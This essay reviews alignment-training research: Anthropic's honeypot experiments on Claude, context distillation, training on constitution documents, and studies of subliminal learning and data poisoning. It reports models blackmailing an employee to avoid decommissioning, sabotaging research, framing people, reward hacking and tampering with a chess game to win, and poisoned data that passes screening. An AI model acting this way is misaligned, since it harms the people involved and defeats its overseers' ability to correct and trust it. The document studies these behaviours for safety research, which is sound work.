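A closer test is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in staged ethical dilemmas called honeypots. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to decommission the model. It can try to save itself by blackmailing the employee. In other honeypots, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

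The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas. Claude answered them, and a language-model judge kept only the transcripts in which Claude resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate to 15%, a surprisingly small gain given that every transcript showed Claude acting well in a similar dilemma. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in ordinary training worked even worse.

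The researchers then had Claude produce the answers with an added system prompt that told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this prompt before training and again kept only the transcripts with good behavior. The rate fell to about 3%.

This is context distillation with a filter. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says the researchers rewrote the responses, but the longer account describes new answers generated under the added prompt. The difference matters because new answers can contain things that no relabeling of the old ones could supply.

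Two published transcripts illustrate the difference. Without the added prompt, an AI that manages ship repairs refuses to sabotage a competitor, but most of its reasoning concerns its assigned goals and the competitor's safety record. With the prompt, an AI facing a similar temptation works through its obligations, notes that changing performance data would be falsification, and plans to object openly through proper channels. Both transcripts would pass a filter for good behavior, but only the second AI says much about why its behavior is good.

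In the most effective dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude drafted each request, revised it to be more realistic, and answered it with part of Anthropic's written principles for the model in its prompt. A new instance of Claude then read the exchange alongside the relevant principles and rewrote the answer to fit them better.

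| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behavior selected | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written under an ethical prompt | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the requests | Similar | 2% |
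| Advice, without rewriting the answers | Similar | 19% |

Almost all of the benefit from the advice data came from the final rewrite. Without that rewrite, the model did only slightly better than with no further training.

### Why training near the test fell short

Honeypot training lowered the score on the honeypots but did not improve results on a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept separate. One explanation is that the training records fit more than one rule. An AI that resists sabotage in a thousand staged office scenarios might have learned to respect other people's interests, or it might equally have learned to avoid the obvious temptation whenever a prompt contains an ambitious goal, a threat of shutdown and a convenient secret. Both rules would give perfect results on similar tests, but only the first would improve behavior in other situations.

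Anthropic included synthetic honeypots in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, for example, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on them. Because the training was so close to the test, a low blackmail rate was also no longer good evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

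The advice data makes such a shortcut harder. Its records contain conversations with a user, while the honeypots require the model to act alone with tools. A model can't pass by repeating what it did in training, so whatever it carries over has to be more general. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit.

Variety seems to help by itself. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and more varied system prompts, to ordinary harmful requests used in safety training. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster, although the difference was small.

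Optimizing against a benchmark can improve behavior beyond what the benchmark tests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had improved scores on several safety benchmarks, and that a model trained with their best method also behaved more safely in a broad multi-turn audit. How far the improvement extends probably depends on how many different rules would produce a good score, and a varied set of benchmarks rules out more of them.

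### What the experiment leaves mixed together

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than teaching the behavior alone. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Like other editors, this one may have changed the style of the answers, and it may have changed the advice too. To check whether the amount of data explained the differences between the honeypot datasets, the researchers used 8,000 transcripts from each and got similar results. They did not report a version in which the editor improved the writing without seeing the principles, or one that kept the improved advice but removed the reasons.

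The 19-to-1 and 15-to-3 comparisons also don't fully agree. For the honeypots, an ethical prompt during generation was enough to bring the rate down to 3%. The advice answers were also generated with such a prompt, yet training on them without the rewrite left the rate at 19%. The prompts differed, so their wording could explain the gap. It may also be that moderately good reasoning is enough when the training situation resembles the test, but better examples are needed when the two are less alike.

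"Reasoning" here means the explanation that a user sees, because the researchers had switched off Claude's extended thinking, the private reasoning it can do before answering. The experiment therefore shows that training on better explanations changed what the model did, but not that the model acts because of the reasons it gives. A model could learn to attach a good explanation to a choice it would have made anyway.

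Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 sometimes did so in up to 96% of runs. The later models were also trained with new reinforcement learning environments and rewards, among other changes, so we can't tell from their scores how much the rewritten advice contributed. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why several of their methods work, and that other companies' models might respond differently.

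### The case that the value was already there

Everyone agrees that the rewritten answers changed Claude, but people disagree about where the value came from. Some think training drew out something the model already had, while others think the editor and its written principles supplied it.

The first view is supported by the fact that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, drafted the advice, rewrote it and was then trained on the result. When rewriting, it had no extra knowledge or skill, only a set of principles to read and a second attempt at the answer. A model that can write a thoughtful answer when asked must already represent most of what such an answer requires.

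In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The underlying network was the same, so it was already capable of the good behavior, which depended partly on the character the model was playing. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the honeypots read like the opening of a dramatic story, and that the model falls back on what AIs in science fiction tend to do. Most of its earlier safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so it had little else to draw on.

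Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios, but the model's misalignment rate fell significantly. The stories seem to have changed which character the model was likely to play.

Anthropic takes a similar view of the model's starting point in *Claude's constitution*, the published version of the principles. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, having learned from so much human text. On this view, the principles draw out what the model already knows.

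### The case that the editor supplied it

The 19% result is the strongest evidence for the other view. If the value had been fully available to Claude, its first answers should have shown it, especially since some of the principles were in the prompt. The answers improved only after an editor compared each one with the text and changed it.

Some of the principles also settle questions on which decent people disagree. In a sample from the advice data, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attacks are moving faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to recommend a number, says the decision belongs with the operations teams and company leaders, and suggests a tiered system. Another thoughtful adviser might have proposed 20% and explained the risks. Human writing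 contains both kinds of advice, so a preference for Claude's kind has to come from a more specific source.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on these documents together with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than the same information in chat form, which suggests that the model was learning facts it had not known. Models that recalled those facts better also tended to blackmail less. Models that started with this training kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

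*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for text about AI in general. Models pretrained on extra positive discussion of AI were better aligned than models that received only the usual later training, and most of the benefit came from the last tenth of pretraining.

But the effect of such documents isn't reliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs late in pretraining. The bad examples worsened behavior in closely related settings, but training the model to reason tended to remove the effect. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, the model's behavior didn't differ substantially between the two kinds of document, which suggests that neither kind taught it much about values.

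### Endorsing a value without acting on it

A model can also learn a principle well enough to defend it and still not act on it. *Shallow Beliefs* trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view when challenged and approved of its own hacks.

The researchers wanted the belief to inoculate the model against emergent misalignment, but it increased misalignment instead. After reinforcement learning on tests that the model could cheat, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. Putting a similar message in the training prompt did prevent emergent misalignment.

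Documents could still teach new associations. When they linked reward hacking to ethical stances previously unconnected to it, models that learned to hack also adopted those stances. The researchers conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one. For the bakery assistant, this suggests that a new rule about subscription pricing may be easy to teach, while an established link between being helpful and being encouraging may be hard to break. Asking the assistant whether it believes in candor would not show whether training had broken that link or only added a new association.

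The two views are partly compatible, because a model can know how to express a value without giving it priority. Pretraining may teach the model to express many values, leaving the editor to choose which one it prioritizes. Specifying that choice can take little information. If a model can play 1,000 characters equally easily, picking one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so in principle ten perfectly informative labels would be enough. Real training is far less efficient, but the calculation shows how a small dataset could determine which of many familiar values a model acts on.

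### Traits in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, an editor can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which started as a copy of the same model, became more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

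The student model already had information about cats and could already generate text saying that it liked them. It lacked a preference for cats over owls, which it acquired from the teacher through patterns in the numbers. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying the model's existing tendencies rather than transmitting entirely new information. They attribute the effects to weak correlations in the training data that are each negligible alone but add up over many examples.

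In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on something the student lacks entirely. To get a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, they created a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others. A teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the task well. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and general answers, after removing all digits and related words.

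The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. But it did so only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words at each position. When it was trained on the text alone, it learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did, and its predictions were useless.

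Strengthening an existing skill was easier. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and a student trained on the text of those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. When both models were trained with a more restricted form of fine-tuning, the student reached 59.8%. Training on answers from the original model made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that ordinary text mostly strengthens what a model can already do. Engineers who edit answers also normally train on text alone.

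The same researchers also tested a behavior closer to a value. In this test, an agent plays chess against an engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained on number lists from a teacher that always cheated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, these students had access to the teacher's probabilities.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies using teachers that love a particular animal don't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or just a stronger association with the animal. A student with a strong enough association with owls will name the owl as its favorite animal, and might also name it as its greatest fear. Similarly, a model trained on essays about honesty may talk about honesty more often without lying less.

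### A trait passed on by labels alone

In those experiments the teacher wrote the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the teacher supplied only the labels, which makes it the closest test of relabeling in the strict sense. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge based on the same model calculated how much more likely each list became when a system prompt described the judge as loving cats. The list with the largest increase was labeled as preferred, and the list with the smallest as rejected.

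Training the student on these pairs with DPO made it choose cats more often than a control model did, and swapping the winners and losers made it choose them less often. The student's lists contained nothing about animals, so its recorded behavior showed no preference to reward. A second round of labeling strengthened the effect in some cases. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas. The main method also needs the judge's exact probabilities, and results with a judge that reads the lists and names a winner are preliminary.

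This is consistent with the table of weighted answers, since the weights still only made some number lists more common than others. The preference for cats appeared in answers to a different question because the network uses some of the same features for both. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* makes the general point that a dataset can carry a signal that is invisible in any single example. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), that paper's method produces such effects by selecting existing preference pairs based on how well they agree with a teacher given a biased prompt.

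### How much the effect depends on the setup

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of a certain size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended so heavily on the system prompt that what the student learned hardly counts as a value. A student trained to favor wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

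Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They also found that teacher and student don't have to start as the same model, although it helps. Among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when they differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports that the effect varies widely between models, with essentially no effect in one of them, Ministral.

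These results are relevant to the Claude experiment, where the editor and student were the same model. An editor given Anthropic's principles resembles a teacher told that it loves cats. Some of the benefit of its rewriting could therefore come from patterns in the wording that are unrelated to the reasons it gives. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by having an unrelated model paraphrase the rewritten advice before training. If the benefit remained, the reasons or the advice itself would be the more likely cause.

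The same channel could carry unwanted traits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that adding clean data does not always neutralize poisoned data. Engineers who read a sample of edited answers can therefore miss problems, so they also have to test the trained model.

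Engineers could measure an editor's influence by giving the same bakery drafts to two copies of it with opposed principles. One would put candor first, and the other would support whatever the user has decided. The engineers would then train a separate student on each set of edited answers. If both students became more candid, the model's existing tendencies probably caused most of the change. If each student followed its own editor, the principles caused it. Before counting either result as a value, the engineers would also need to ask the students about the novelist's contract, or something else that no bakery record could have prepared them for.
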